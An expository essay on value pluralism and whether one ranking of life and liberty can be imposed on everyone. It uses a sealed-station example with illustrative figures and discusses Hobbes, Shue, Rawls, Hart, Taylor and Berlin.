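# Value pluralism and whether one moral ranking can be imposed on everyone

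## What it means to rank values and to impose a ranking

Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, such as liberty, welfare and justice, and that none of them reduces to another or to a common one. Value monism holds that all goods reduce to one ultimate value, such as welfare. Blum (2023) notes in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* that monism predominated for most of the history of philosophy but that only a few contemporary authors defend it. The dispute is also political, because governments, hospitals and prisons make rules that put one good ahead of another, and the people who live under those rules do not all weigh the goods the same way.

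Some of the clearest conflicts between values are between freedom and safety. Suppose a research station is sealed against a climate that kills an unprotected person within minutes. The residents like to go outside, and occasionally one of them dies doing so. If the director locks the outer door, fewer people will die. Some residents want it locked, others would rather take the risk, and nobody can leave the station until the relief ship comes.

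The quarrel over the door raises three questions that are easily confused. The first, about people, is whether the residents really rank freedom and survival differently. Interviews or a record of their choices would help answer it. The second, about value, is whether freedom and survival have one correct ranking, so that some of the residents are mistaken. The third, about authority, is whether the director may lock the door on residents who object. A moral ranking here means an ordering of values, or of options by the values they realise, that determines which prevails in a conflict. Imposing a ranking means making people live by it whether they accept it or not.

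### Why no answer settles the other questions

Gowans's *Moral Relativism* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly distinguishes an empirical, a metaethical and a normative thesis. The empirical thesis is that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality. The metaethical thesis is that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to some group's outlook. The normative thesis is that people should tolerate those whose moral judgments they reject. "Moral relativism" here means the metaethical thesis, extended to include the outlook of a single person.

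Relativists usually argue from disagreement, but Gowans reports that philosophers generally agree that disagreement alone does not establish relativism. The relativist also has to show that reason could not settle the dispute, and some disputes that look moral are about something else. Two residents may care equally about staying alive and differ only over how often outings are fatal, in which case accurate accident records would settle their disagreement. Agreement does not prove a ranking correct either, because residents who all put survival first could still all be wrong, unless relativism is true and their shared outlook makes the ranking correct.

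Suppose that survival does outrank freedom and that the director knows it. She then knows that the residents who want the door open are mistaken, but it doesn't follow that she may lock them in. Similarly, being right about a patient's diet doesn't entitle a doctor to padlock the patient's fridge. Even moral objectivists, who hold that moral judgments are true or false for everyone, typically say that judging a society wrong in some respect does not by itself give anyone a reason to interfere with it.

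Discovering instead that no ranking is correct would not settle the matter in favour of tolerance, though many people expect it to. A relativist cannot claim that tolerance is right for every society, because relativists think no moral truth applies to all of them. "People ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. Pluralists face a similar difficulty. The political theorist William Galston has argued that goods are many and incommensurable, and that people should therefore be free to live as they choose so long as they do not harm others in certain ways. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, says outright that Galston is wrong. The inference does look weak in the case of the station. If neither a locked door nor an open one is better, a director who locks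 it has not chosen the worse option.

A claim about value supports a claim about authority only with an extra premise about authority. The relativist David Wong once proposed that no one should interfere with people unless he could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Combined with relativism, this principle protects more people than it otherwise would, because a society with different basic values may have no reason to accept the justification offered. But the case against interference rests mostly on the principle, which Wong took from Kant, who was no relativist. The principle resembles the requirement of public justification, which says that a coercive rule needs reasons that each reasonable person subject to it can accept. *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (Larmore 1994) treats this requirement as a distinctively modern idea.

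Counting the residents' rankings also does not decide who may lock the door. Their disagreement is only a reason to ask whether the director may overrule some of them. Even if they had all put survival first, they could still have denied her the right to lock them in, just as some people who want to stop drinking do not want the police to stop them. Relativism and tolerance do seem to be psychologically linked. Gowans cites studies in which people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant, and people who regard a moral issue as objective tend to be somewhat less tolerant. These findings concern temperament as much as argument, and they do not settle whether the relativists have good grounds for their tolerance.

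### One value, several values and one ranking

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Value Pluralism* (2006), Mason distinguishes two levels at which a theory can be pluralist. A non-foundational pluralist accepts that friendship, knowledge and beauty are all worth having, but traces their worth to one more basic value. A foundational pluralist denies that there is one such value. Almost everyone is a pluralist at the non-foundational level. Even a hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only ultimate value, can call friendship good for the pleasure it brings. Monists and pluralists therefore disagree about the foundational level. W. D. Ross was a foundational pluralist because he thought that people have several basic duties, with no common basis from which they could all be derived.

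An argument in Tucker's *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism* shows how little the non-foundational claim commits anyone to. If believing that more than one thing is good made someone a pluralist, anyone who thought two different lives were good would be a pluralist, and there would be no monists. Counting kinds of thing doesn't help, because lives and outcomes are different kinds of thing, and any plausible theory counts some of each as good. Tucker proposes counting explanations instead. A hedonist thinks each item on her list of goods is there because it is an episode of pleasure or has such episodes as parts. One property explains the whole list, so she is a monist. Someone who needs beauty as well as pleasure to explain his list is a pluralist in what Tucker calls the weak sense. A strong pluralist also believes that goodness itself comes in several irreducible kinds.

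The difference matters for classifying philosophers. G. E. Moore thought that some things are good as instances of pleasure and others as instances of beauty, but he also believed that all of them have a single property, goodness, in varying degrees. Tucker calls him a weak pluralist and Mason calls him a foundational monist, though they don't disagree about what he believed. Monist theories can be hard to classify too. A theory on which well-being is the only value may be monist in name only, because "well-being" may be just a collective name for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and so on.

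Most monist theories imply a correct ranking, since the better option is the one with more of the ultimate value. Pluralists disagree about whether a correct ranking exists. The philosopher James Griffin argued that people can rank very different things by their worth to a life even if those things don't all share a super-value, though Mason doubts whether "worth to one's life" is more than another name for a super-value. Blum calls pluralists who allow a common standard of comparison moderate, and finds relatively few of them. The majority, including Isaiah Berlin, are radical pluralists, who deny that conflicting ultimate values share any such standard. Galston builds something close to this denial into his definition of pluralism, which excludes any theory that places many goods in one comprehensive hierarchy. That usage obscures the possibility that there are several ultimate values and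 still a correct order among them.

A monist need not want everyone to decide by the ultimate value. Philosophers commonly distinguish a criterion of right action from a procedure for making decisions, and someone who thinks only welfare matters can consistently believe that people fare better when they decide for themselves about the door.

Pluralism does not entail relativism either. A person can hold that liberty and life are both ultimate values for everybody. According to Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, pluralists differ from relativists in accepting rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. Berlin, who called his own view pluralism, rejected the label "relativism". Some positions do combine the two. Wong argues that human nature and the needs of social life limit which moralities can be true, but that several moralities fall within those limits, often with the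 same values in a different order of priority. On a view like his, one station could be right to lock its door and another right to leave it open, even with the same climate and accident rate, because the two communities differ in their basic values. This is a stronger claim than saying that a locked door is right where outings are deadly and wrong where they are merely cold. Someone who says only that is not a relativist, since he applies one standard to two sets of circumstances.

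Political pluralism is a view about what restrictions governments may put on people's freedom to act according to their values. Some political pluralists base it on value pluralism, but a monist could also defend toleration. Political philosophers also use the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that citizens of a liberal democracy differ morally. Johannsen (2021), in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy*, argues that value pluralism is part of the best explanation of that fact. If he is right, what people believe is some evidence about what value is like, though neither entails the other.

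### Exchange rates and lexical priority

A ranking of two values can either set an exchange rate between them or give one lexical priority over the other. An exchange rate is how much of one value a person would give up for a given amount of the other. Under lexical priority, any gain in the first value outranks every gain in the second, however large. The term comes from dictionary order, in which a word's second letter matters only among words that share the first. A life-first rule gives the preservation of life lexical priority over other values, and a liberty-first rule gives that priority to liberty or to a list of basic liberties.

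*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Griffin's definitions of lexical priority, which he called trumping, and of a weaker relation, discontinuity. Value A trumps value B when any amount of A, however small, is worth more than any amount of B, however large. With discontinuity, enough of A may outrank any amount of B, or, once people have enough of B, any amount of A may outrank any further amount of B. John Stuart Mill's claim about higher and lower pleasures fits this pattern if it means that no quantity of bodily pleasure outweighs a certain amount of intellectual pleasure. Where there is a discontinuity, people can trade two values against each other over part of the range, but not past some point.

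Griffin listed trumping and discontinuity as forms of incommensurability. This is confusing, because neither has to prevent people from comparing two options, and both are compatible with measuring the values concerned precisely. For example, a director who follows a life-first rule knows which regime to choose once she has the death rates, and she needs to consider the residents' freedom only to break a tie.

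### The station in numbers

Suppose the director can adopt one of three regimes. Under Confined, the outer door stays locked except for essential work. Under Supervised, residents may go out with a guide and a permit. Under Open, they may go out when they like. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each resident scores a regime as freedom minus *k* times deaths. Freedom runs from 0 to 10, and deaths are per 10,000 people a year. The resident's exchange rate, *k*, is the number of points of freedom he or she would give up to lower the death rate by one.

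| | Confined | Supervised | Open | Resident's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom (out of 10) | 2 | 6 | 9 | |
| Deaths per 10,000 people a year | 1 | 5 | 20 | |
| Score with *k* = 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 7 | Open |
| Score with *k* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1 | Supervised |
| Score with *k* = 2 | 0 | −4 | −31 | Confined |

In a station of a hundred people, these rates would mean an average of one death every hundred years under Confined, one every twenty years under Supervised and one every five years under Open. The three residents accept the same death rates and freedom scores, and disagree only about *k*. Open and Supervised tie when 9 − 20*k* = 6 − 5*k*, so *k* = 0.2. Supervised and Confined tie when 6 − 5*k* = 2 − *k*, so *k* = 1. Open therefore scores highest when *k* is below 0.2, Supervised when it is between 0.2 and 1, and Confined when it is above 1. Whichever regime the director adopts,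 two of the three residents will live under one they would not have chosen.

A life-first rule picks Confined for all three, because Confined has the fewest deaths, and a liberty-first rule picks Open for all three. The resident with *k* = 2 also wants Confined, but her agreement with the life-first rule depends on the numbers. If Supervised had 1.01 deaths per 10,000 instead of 5, it would cause only one more death per million people a year than Confined. Her score for Supervised would rise to 3.98, against 0 for Confined, and she would switch to Supervised, while the life-first rule would still pick Confined. To keep agreeing with the rule, she would need a *k* above 400. A smaller difference in risk would require an even higher *k*, so no finite exchange rate matches lexical priority in every case.

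A discontinuity in a resident's ranking can also change his choice. Suppose the resident with *k* = 0.1, who chose Open, comes to think that 6 points of freedom are enough, so that beyond 6 any saving of life outranks any further freedom. Below 6 he trades the two as before. Only 6 points of Open's freedom now count in that trade, so Open scores 6 minus 2 for its deaths, or 4, while Supervised still scores 5.5. He switches to Supervised even though his exchange rate has not changed.

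Choices are also a poor guide to rankings when people disagree about the facts. If the resident with *k* = 0.5 thought that Open killed 5 people in 10,000 rather than the official figure of 20, she would score it at 6.5 and vote for it. An observer who saw only her vote would wrongly conclude that she cared less about survival than she does.

The freedom scale is the weakest part of the example because a freedom score, unlike a count of deaths, depends on what one takes freedom to be. The residents could reasonably reject the scores in the table. Someone who measures freedom by the number of outings a person can make might well give Supervised a 6. Someone who thinks that a person is unfree whenever another can refuse her permission might give it a 3, close to Confined, because the guide and the permit office can both refuse. At 3, the resident with *k* = 0.5 scores Supervised at 0.5 and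 Confined at 1.5, so she switches to Confined with no change in how she weighs freedom against life. The formula also subtracts the same number of points for every extra death, and it assumes that each resident has a definite *k*, which a radical pluralist would deny.

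## The case for one fixed ranking, with life first or liberty first

Defenders of a fixed ranking often start with the problems of deciding without one. An official who weighs freedom against safety case by case can decide two similar cases in opposite ways, and nobody can show that she made a mistake, because she had no standard to depart from. With a published ranking, officials are more likely to treat like cases alike, people can plan around their decisions, and an outsider with the same facts can check the result. *Lexical priority* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, presents the American philosopher John Rawls's theory partly in this light, as a systematic alternative to the intuitive balancing of values in ordinary moral thinking. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) counts it as an advantage of his principles that they guarantee certain liberties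 directly, so that nobody's freedom of conscience depends on a conjecture about what would produce the greatest net balance of social interests.

A deeper argument for monism, which Blum calls the Incomparability Argument, is that if liberty and life are both ultimate values, with nothing more basic behind them, it is hard to see how anyone could weigh one against the other. Asked whether apples are better than oranges, people tend to answer that both are good in their own way, which doesn't help someone who can buy only one. Some pluralists reply that a person of practical wisdom simply sees which value matters more in a given case, but by their own account she cannot justify her choice any further, so nobody else can check it. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, have a simpler explanation. They value freedom and survival for the welfare each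 brings, so they can compare the two by how much welfare is at stake. A utilitarian can therefore explain how it could be sensible to cross a busy road to buy a newspaper, trading a little safety for a little convenience. Not every monist can do the same, since Plato, as Blum notes, thought that the good was beyond measurement.

The monist argument goes too far, though, because people can rank options consistently without a common measure of value. They can do so by giving one value lexical priority over another. Rawls remarks in a footnote that an agent with a lexical ordering has no utility function, which means that no formula can give every option a number so that the better of any two options always has the higher number. Suppose that safety has lexical priority over freedom and that both vary continuously. At each level of safety, the formula must give full freedom a higher number than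 no freedom, so each level takes up its own stretch of the number line. These stretches cannot overlap, because full freedom at one level of safety ranks below no freedom at any higher level. Each stretch contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so the formula cannot exist. The ordering still ranks any two options, and a person who follows it never contradicts herself, even though she has two ultimate values and neither derives from a deeper one.

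A rule that put punctuality above everything would be as consistent, predictable and easy to check as one that put life first. These qualities are a reason to have some fixed ranking, but defenders of a life-first or liberty-first rule still have to show that theirs is the correct one. Utilitarians would not give lexical priority to either life or liberty, except perhaps as a rule of thumb, since they trade both off against other sources of welfare.

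### The arguments for putting life first

The best-known argument starts from the fact that life is a precondition of everything else:

1. Nobody can enjoy freedom, friendship, knowledge or any other good without being alive.
2. If people need one good in order to enjoy any of the others, that good comes first whenever it conflicts with them.
3. Therefore, the preservation of life comes first.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Where no government is strong enough to keep the peace, he argued, people live in continual fear of violent death. They have no farming, trade or science, because nobody can count on living to enjoy the results. They therefore have good reason to hand over most of their freedom to a sovereign who can protect them.

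Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) makes a similar argument about rights rather than goods. Shue called a right basic if people must enjoy it to enjoy any other right. Physical security qualifies, because someone who can expect a beating for attending a meeting does not really enjoy a right of assembly. Shue argued that giving up a basic right for the sake of another right would be self-defeating, since the other right depends on it.

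Another argument for putting life first is that death is irreversible. A government that confines people needlessly can release and compensate them later, but it can do nothing for the dead. A prudent rule guards against the mistakes people cannot correct, so it would favour life. A third argument is that people want very different things but must all be alive to pursue them, and a rule that binds everyone should rest on what everyone needs. This argument is attractive in a society whose members do not share a religion or a philosophy.

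Hobbes and Shue support the life-first side less than they seem to. Hobbes said that the sovereign's task was the safety of the people, but he took safety to include the other contentments of life that people acquire by lawful work, as well as survival. He also observed that most people would rather risk their lives than leave an insult unavenged, which suggests that they don't all rank survival first. He did think that a man cannot give away certain rights, including the right to resist people who come to kill, wound or imprison him. But these rights protect a man against others, and don't give anyone the authority to keep him alive when he would rather take a risk.

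Shue's list of basic rights is even harder to reconcile with ranking life first, because it includes physical security and subsistence but also some liberties, including political participation and freedom of physical movement. If a benevolent dictator keeps all his subjects safe and well fed, but they have no way to protest or resist should he change his mind, they do not enjoy their safety as a right. The argument for counting security as a basic right therefore applies to certain liberties too, and it cannot be used to rank security above them.

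### Whether a precondition comes first

The second premise of the precondition argument is the weak one. People also need food to enjoy anything, including life, so the same premise would rank food above life, and giving someone extra food would take priority over saving a life. The natural reply is that people need only *enough* food, and that food has no special claim once they have it. The same is true of safety, because people must be alive to be free but do not need the lowest possible risk of death.

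Suppose a woman has forty years left to live, and a precaution would remove a one-in-a-million chance that she dies today. One millionth of forty years is about 21 minutes, so the precaution adds that much to her life on average. A life-first rule would require her to accept any loss of freedom for it, including forty years indoors. If life is valuable because it makes other goods possible, giving up nearly all of those goods for 21 more minutes of life makes no sense. A defender of the rule would have to say that life has value beyond anything the person does with it.

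Ordinary choices also conflict with the life-first rule. People drive to see friends, knowing that drivers sometimes die, and governments set speed limits well above the speed that would minimise deaths. Many drivers may never think about the risk, or may misjudge it, but road-safety engineers, who know the figures, also drive to the cinema. Common behaviour can be wrong, so this does not refute the rule, but anyone who accepted it would have to condemn almost every car journey that does not itself save a life.

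The appeal to irreversibility supports caution more than it supports lexical priority. Imprisonment also causes irreversible loss, since a prisoner released at forty does not get his thirties back. Death is special because it ends a person's chance to change her mind or to benefit when others change theirs. This is a strong reason to wait when the facts are unclear and waiting does little harm. But if avoiding irreversible loss came before everything else, nobody could sensibly accept a general anaesthetic for surgery to cure a painful but not life-threatening condition, because a few patients die under anaesthetic.

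Universal need is not a reason to rank life above liberty either, because Rawls made much the same appeal for liberty. His theory relies on primary goods, which are things people generally need whatever their aims, and the basic liberties come first on his list. People can also agree that they all need something and still disagree about when to give it up. Religious martyrs, for example, needed their lives to practise their religion but chose to die anyway.

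### The sanctity of life

The belief that human life is sacred might fill the gap in the precondition argument, because on that view life has value beyond what a person does with it. But "the sanctity of life" may refer to a ban on killing or to a duty to prolong life. A ban on intentionally killing innocent people can be absolute, because everyone can always obey it by not killing anyone. An absolute duty to prolong life would be much harder to follow, because two patients may need the same ventilator, and a hospital could always spend more to give someone one more day of life.

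Roman Catholic teaching forbids the intentional killing of innocent people without exception, but it does not require patients to accept every treatment that might prolong their lives. Pope Pius XII told doctors in 1957 that people are normally bound to use only ordinary means of preserving life, meaning those that do not impose a grave burden on themselves or others. A Catholic patient may therefore refuse a harsh treatment even if she expects to die sooner without it.

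Jewish law comes closer to ranking the duty to save life above all others. The duty overrides almost every commandment, including Sabbath rest. But the rabbis made exceptions for murder, idolatry and certain forbidden sexual relations, which a person must not commit even to save a life.

A ban on killing gives little support to a life-first rule about safety. An official who lets adults take a risk may be wrong to do so, but she does not kill anyone. To justify confining them, she would need a duty to prolong life that outranks their freedom, and the Catholic position shows that people can regard life as sacred without accepting such a duty.

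### Life first only where danger is great

A more modest version gives life priority only below a certain level of safety. Hobbes's description of life without government is persuasive because the danger he describes is extreme. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, defends Rawls's liberty-first ranking, but he accepts that people need a basic minimum of physical security. A person under continual threat of violent death, whether from civil unrest or unchecked crime, would struggle to make and revise plans for her life, even if the government compensated her in other ways. At that level of danger, making people safer also makes them freer. Once people are reasonably safe, the risk of death becomes one consideration among others, which they can trade off against freedom.

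This version handles the examples that count against the strict one. It permits driving, and it explains why people who put up with a curfew during a civil war would object to the same curfew in a quiet suburb. The precondition argument also supports this version better than the strict one, since people do need some safety before they can do much else.

The priority on safety still needs careful wording. In a very dangerous city, a curfew that cut each person's yearly risk of death by one in a million would achieve almost nothing, and the general danger would not justify unlimited sacrifices for it. Getting people to a tolerable level of safety deserves priority, but a small step that leaves them in nearly as much danger as before has a much weaker claim.

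### Rawls's priority of liberty

Rawls gives the most developed defence of the opposite ranking, which puts liberty first. He wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that justice does not allow a greater good for others to make up for some people's loss of freedom. He proposed two principles for the main institutions of a society. The first gives each person a right to the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged members of society most. The first principle has lexical priority, so a government may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberties, and never for wealth, efficiency or a fairer distribution of jobs.

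Rawls's basic liberties are freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that belong to the rule of law. He insisted that he gave no priority to liberty as such, and he wanted the list short because every addition weakens the protection of the most important liberties and brings back the balancing that the priority was meant to avoid. His view is therefore much narrower than a general right to do as one likes. It would not oblige the director of the sealed station to let people go outside whenever they wished, though permanent confinement might well violate the liberty of the person.

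The priority is severe for the liberties on the list. Taylor imagines a law that fines people for advocating racist or sexist doctrines, on the grounds that such doctrines keep employers from giving jobs to the best candidates. Rawls's ranking rules out this law because fair equality of opportunity ranks below the basic liberties. It also rules out a law against preaching poverty, as Jesus does in the Gospels, even if the preaching would shrink the economy and leave less to redistribute to the worst off. Rawls adds that a government may not restrict people's basic liberties for economic gain, even if those same people receive the gain.

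The ranking conflicts with safety most clearly over freedom of speech. In *Dennis* (1951), the United States Supreme Court adopted a formula under which judges, in effect, multiply the gravity of a feared evil by its probability and ask whether the result justifies restricting speech. Rawls objects that this treats free speech as one more item in a calculation of social advantage. Under the formula, a grave enough evil could justify censorship even if it were remote. In his view, a government may suppress political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when democratic institutions can no longer work or protect themselves. War alone does not qualify, since Americans held free elections between 1862 and 1864, during the Civil War. Rawls concludes that no emergency in the country's history had justified suppressing political speech.

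Rawls gave liberty priority only under what he called reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society could establish the basic liberties effectively if it had the political will. Those conditions depend on its culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of economic development, which need not be especially high. Where the conditions are not met, a society may limit some liberties if that is necessary for everyone to enjoy them later.

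Why would anyone accept such a ranking? Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, their talents or their view of a good life. He calls this situation the original position, and the ignorance it imposes the veil of ignorance. The parties, as he calls the people who choose, act as representatives and try to do as well as they can for those they represent. *A Theory of Justice* contains three arguments that the parties would give liberty priority:

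- **Self-respect.** People need a secure sense of their own worth. In a society with unequal incomes, equal citizenship can supply it, but a person with fewer basic liberties than others would find that status humiliating.
- **Conscience.** A party does not know whether the person she represents belongs to a religious majority or to a small sect. If she gambled on the majority, she would show that she did not understand what a religious conviction is.
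- **The hierarchy of interests.** Free people care most about being able to form and revise their aims. They put this ahead of acquiring the means to pursue whatever aims they happen to have.

On Taylor's reading of Rawls, the argument from conscience resembles Hobbes's claim that no one can give up the right to resist a killer. Both arguments rest on the claim that people cannot reliably keep an agreement that might require them to accept death or violate their conscience. A believer who expects damnation if she abandons her rites may be psychologically unable to obey a law against them, however sincerely she agreed to it in advance.

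### Hart's objections and Rawls's revision

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published the most influential criticism of this ranking in 1973. Rawls's first principle at the time promised each person the most extensive total system of equal basic liberties, and Hart doubted that this made sense. As teaching notes from Pomona College explain, one person's rights limit another person's liberties, so people must judge which liberty is more valuable when liberties conflict. The rules of a debating society, for example, stop members from speaking whenever they like but allow them to hear one another. Members cannot decide whether to adopt such rules by measuring how much liberty they would have with and without them.

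Hart also thought that the priority rule, taken literally, would forbid restrictions that almost everyone accepts. If a government may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of basic liberties, it cannot stop a newspaper from publishing someone's private affairs, because privacy was not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. People limit liberty to prevent many sorts of harm, and not all of them are losses of basic liberty.

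Hart's most serious objection concerned the original position, where Rawls had said the parties would choose the arrangement whose worst outcome was least bad. In a fairly poor country, one person might gladly give up some political rights for a large rise in income, but the priority of liberty would forbid the exchange. Another might value those rights above money, but lose them in a society without that priority because her neighbours preferred the income. Which of them is worse off seems to depend on what each cares about, and the veil of ignorance hides this from the parties. If they cannot tell which outcome is worse, they cannot use Rawls's rule to choose between the two societies.

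Rawls accepted that Hart had found two serious gaps in his theory, and revised it. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* replaces "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties with a "fully adequate scheme", which does not maximise anything. The scheme has to secure the conditions in which citizens can develop and use what Rawls calls the two moral powers: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. He says it would be absurd to maximise these powers by counting how often people deliberately affirm their way of life.

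The revision also gives Rawls a way to settle conflicts between liberties. Each basic liberty has a central range of application, and it matters more the more citizens need it to exercise their moral powers. Rules of debate regulate speech without restricting what anyone may argue for, so they leave the central range intact. A law against libeling a private person also leaves it intact, because such libel has no bearing on citizens' judgments about whether their society is just. Advocating revolution does bear on those judgments, and Rawls would protect it fully, short of incitement to imminent violence.

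This is a reasonable answer to Hart on quantity and at least the beginning of one on privacy, because a ban on publishing a private citizen's medical records need not restrict the central range of free speech. Much then depends on where that range ends. Rawls's followers can say that no restriction inside it is ever permissible, but they need judgment to draw its boundary, and two careful people could draw it differently.

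Rawls is less successful with the comparison of worst outcomes. He now says that the priority of liberty rests on a liberal conception of the person, and not, as Hart had thought, on rational interests alone. The parties treat religious, philosophical and moral convictions as non-negotiable. This helps them rank the outcomes, but it builds much of the answer into the description of the people they represent. Rawls admits this, and says that if somebody insists that every interest has a rate of exchange with every other, "we have reached an impasse". To continue the discussion, one would have to show that the liberties fit into a workable conception of justice that suits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. A person with different convictions would have no particular reason to be persuaded.

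### Taylor's reconstruction

In *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* (2003), Taylor tries to repair Rawls's case without giving up lexical priority. He first argues that Rawls commits what he calls the inference fallacy in most of his arguments. Rawls shows that a liberty serves a very important interest and infers that the liberty must have lexical priority. The self-respect argument is a clear case. Equal citizenship matters a great deal to self-respect, but a minor restriction that applied to everyone equally would not humiliate anyone. In a later essay, Taylor gives the example of a law against Holocaust denial passed for the sake of political stability. Rawls also never explains why self-respect should outrank every other good.

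The precondition argument for life has the same flaw. By Taylor's test, a good has lexical priority only if it is indispensable to an interest that itself has lexical priority. Being alive is indispensable to almost every interest a person has, but a small cut in the risk of death is indispensable to none of them, since people can pursue them without it.

The argument from conscience is stronger, but only for some liberties. People have died rather than break a religious duty, and most people would find it hard to obey a law that took one of their kidneys for somebody else's benefit. The argument is weaker for free speech, because stable democracies have quite varied laws on obscenity and incitement to hatred, and their citizens seem able to live with them.

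Taylor therefore builds on the hierarchy of interests. He connects it to Kant's idea of autonomy, the ability to step back from one's immediate desires and decide which of them to encourage. Rawls calls the capacity to form and revise a plan of life in this way "rationality". If this capacity is what makes people autonomous, Taylor argues, they cannot trade it for other things without giving up their standing as free persons. Their interest in it therefore has lexical priority over their interest in advancing whatever plan they have. The basic liberties share this priority, provided that rationality requires them.

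Taylor's later essay shows why that proviso causes trouble. He thinks a ban on discussing some topic damages rationality in a way that subsidies for other discussions couldn't repair, because people must be free to question the limits of any debate. He is less sure about liberties that support rationality only indirectly. Suppose a government saves money by weakening some procedural safeguards, which slightly raises everyone's chance of arbitrary arrest, and spends the savings on public media. People might be just as able to plan their lives as before. Taylor accepts that such exchanges are possible, so beyond a basic minimum the priority of liberty no longer determines whether to make them.

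The right to vote is even harder to defend on these grounds. Taylor imagines a country that chooses a tenth of its citizens at random before each election and lets only them vote. Civil liberties might be just as secure, and everyone else would save the time it takes to vote. If political rights matter only because they protect other liberties, the scheme is hard to object to. Taylor suggests that political rights instead serve the sense of justice, which people exercise by taking part in making laws. Most people would probably think this comes closer to explaining what is wrong with the lottery.

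Even where the reconstruction works, it rests on an ideal that many thoughtful people reject. Taylor himself says that utilitarians are unlikely to accept a view that ranks rational planning above satisfying desires. A utilitarian can care deeply about liberty and still believe that a large enough gain in welfare would justify a small loss of it. Taylor explains coherently why someone might disagree with her, but gives her little reason to change her mind.

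### Small gains and the placing of thresholds

Lexical priority is least plausible when the gain in the favoured value is tiny. Suppose a government could slightly relax the rules on arrest, so that a few more innocent people spent a night in custody each year, and use the savings for a vaccination programme that prevented thousands of deaths. If freedom from arbitrary arrest has strict priority, the government must refuse. The life-first rule would sacrifice all the basic liberties to prevent a single death. The political philosopher Brian Barry called Rawls's priority for liberty "outlandishly extreme", a description that also fits the life-first rule.

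Defenders can reply that no moral theory fits every case. A reviewer of *A Theory of Justice* in The New York Review of Books noted that Rawls often describes any enlightening moral theory as an approximation that fits peripheral cases loosely. This is a fair reply, and a ranking that was right in nearly all important cases would be valuable. But someone would have to decide which cases are peripheral, and the ranking provides no way to do that.

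Thresholds only partly solve the problem of small gains. A rule might give life priority until the death rate falls to 10 per 10,000 people a year. At 10.1, people must accept any loss of freedom to reach 10. Once they reach it, they may refuse even a minor inconvenience that would bring the rate down to 9.9. The danger hardly changes, so it cannot explain such a large change in what people must give up. A defender could smooth the jump by letting the weight of life rise gradually with the danger, but life would then have a variable exchange rate with freedom rather than lexical priority. Anyone who chooses 10 rather than 5 or 20 has also already decided how much freedom a certain reduction in deaths is worth.

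The material threshold in the liberty-first view raises the same difficulty. Taylor distinguishes three possible thresholds. A formal threshold requires only enough wealth to run courts and police who can protect the liberties. A weak substantive threshold requires enough schools, media and leisure for people to form life plans meaningfully. A strong substantive threshold also requires the means to carry out those plans, such as professional training and start-up funds for businesses. Taylor chooses the weak version, arguing that the liberties exist to help people form plans and that it would be a fetish to insist on them before people can form any.

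His choice follows from his argument. But schooling, leisure and how "meaningful" a life plan is all come in degrees. A government that postponed free elections until every citizen had ten years of schooling would give up more years of political liberty for education than one that required only five. Someone has to judge how long people should wait, and lexical priority cannot guide that judgment, because it does not apply during the wait.

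A lexical rule may still be useful as law, even if it is false as an account of value. Taylor points out that liberal utilitarians might support an absolute constitutional ban on violating the basic liberties, because they expect legislators who can make exceptions to weaken those liberties over time. Courts can enforce a flat ban more easily than an instruction to weigh everything. A similar argument could support a hospital rule that staff always attempt resuscitation unless the patient has refused it in advance, since a nurse in an emergency has no time to weigh freedom against life. The people who write such rules have already weighed these values, and others may reasonably ask how much weight they gave each one.

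## The case that no single ranking is correct

Many pluralists doubt that there is a correct amount of weight to give life or liberty. The most influential of them was Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a political theorist and historian of ideas at Oxford. In his 1958 inaugural lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin attacked the belief that everything people rightly value fits together in a final solution. He blamed that belief, more than any other, for the killing of individuals in the name of great causes, because a ruler who expects to end all conflict forever can justify almost any sacrifice on the way. He found no support for it in ordinary experience, where justice conflicts with generosity, public loyalties conflict with private ones, and people have to choose between equally ultimate ends. He objected that placing all values on one scale treats moral decisions as calculations that a slide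 rule could perform.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Isaiah Berlin* divides the view he opposed into three assumptions: every genuine question has exactly one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and true answers never conflict. A person could reject only the second, for example by thinking that there is a right rule for the station's door but nobody will ever discover it. Berlin went further and thought that when ultimate values collide, there is often no single right answer.

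In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, a 1988 address, Berlin also claimed that a world in which all good things coexist is incoherent as well as unattainable. One of his examples is justice and mercy. A merciful judge punishes an offender less than strict justice requires, and no improvement in the courts could make the same sentence both strictly just and merciful. Some of his other examples are weaker. In a short 1994 credo, quoted in an essay in Persuasion, he said that knowledge can conflict with happiness and gave the example of a person who knows she has an incurable disease. A medical discovery could remove that conflict.

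The quarrel over the station's door could be either kind. If the residents only want exercise and a view, better suits could make outings safe and satisfy everyone. But some may want the freedom to risk their lives, and no suit can resolve that conflict, because a director who guarantees everyone's survival has to take that freedom away.

Berlin called ultimate values objective, although he also described them as human creations. He may have meant only that people do in fact value liberty and are miserable without it, or he may have meant that liberty is good for people because of what human beings are like. Human nature is the firmer basis for calling values objective, since people have also pursued cruelty, and pursuing something hardly makes it good.

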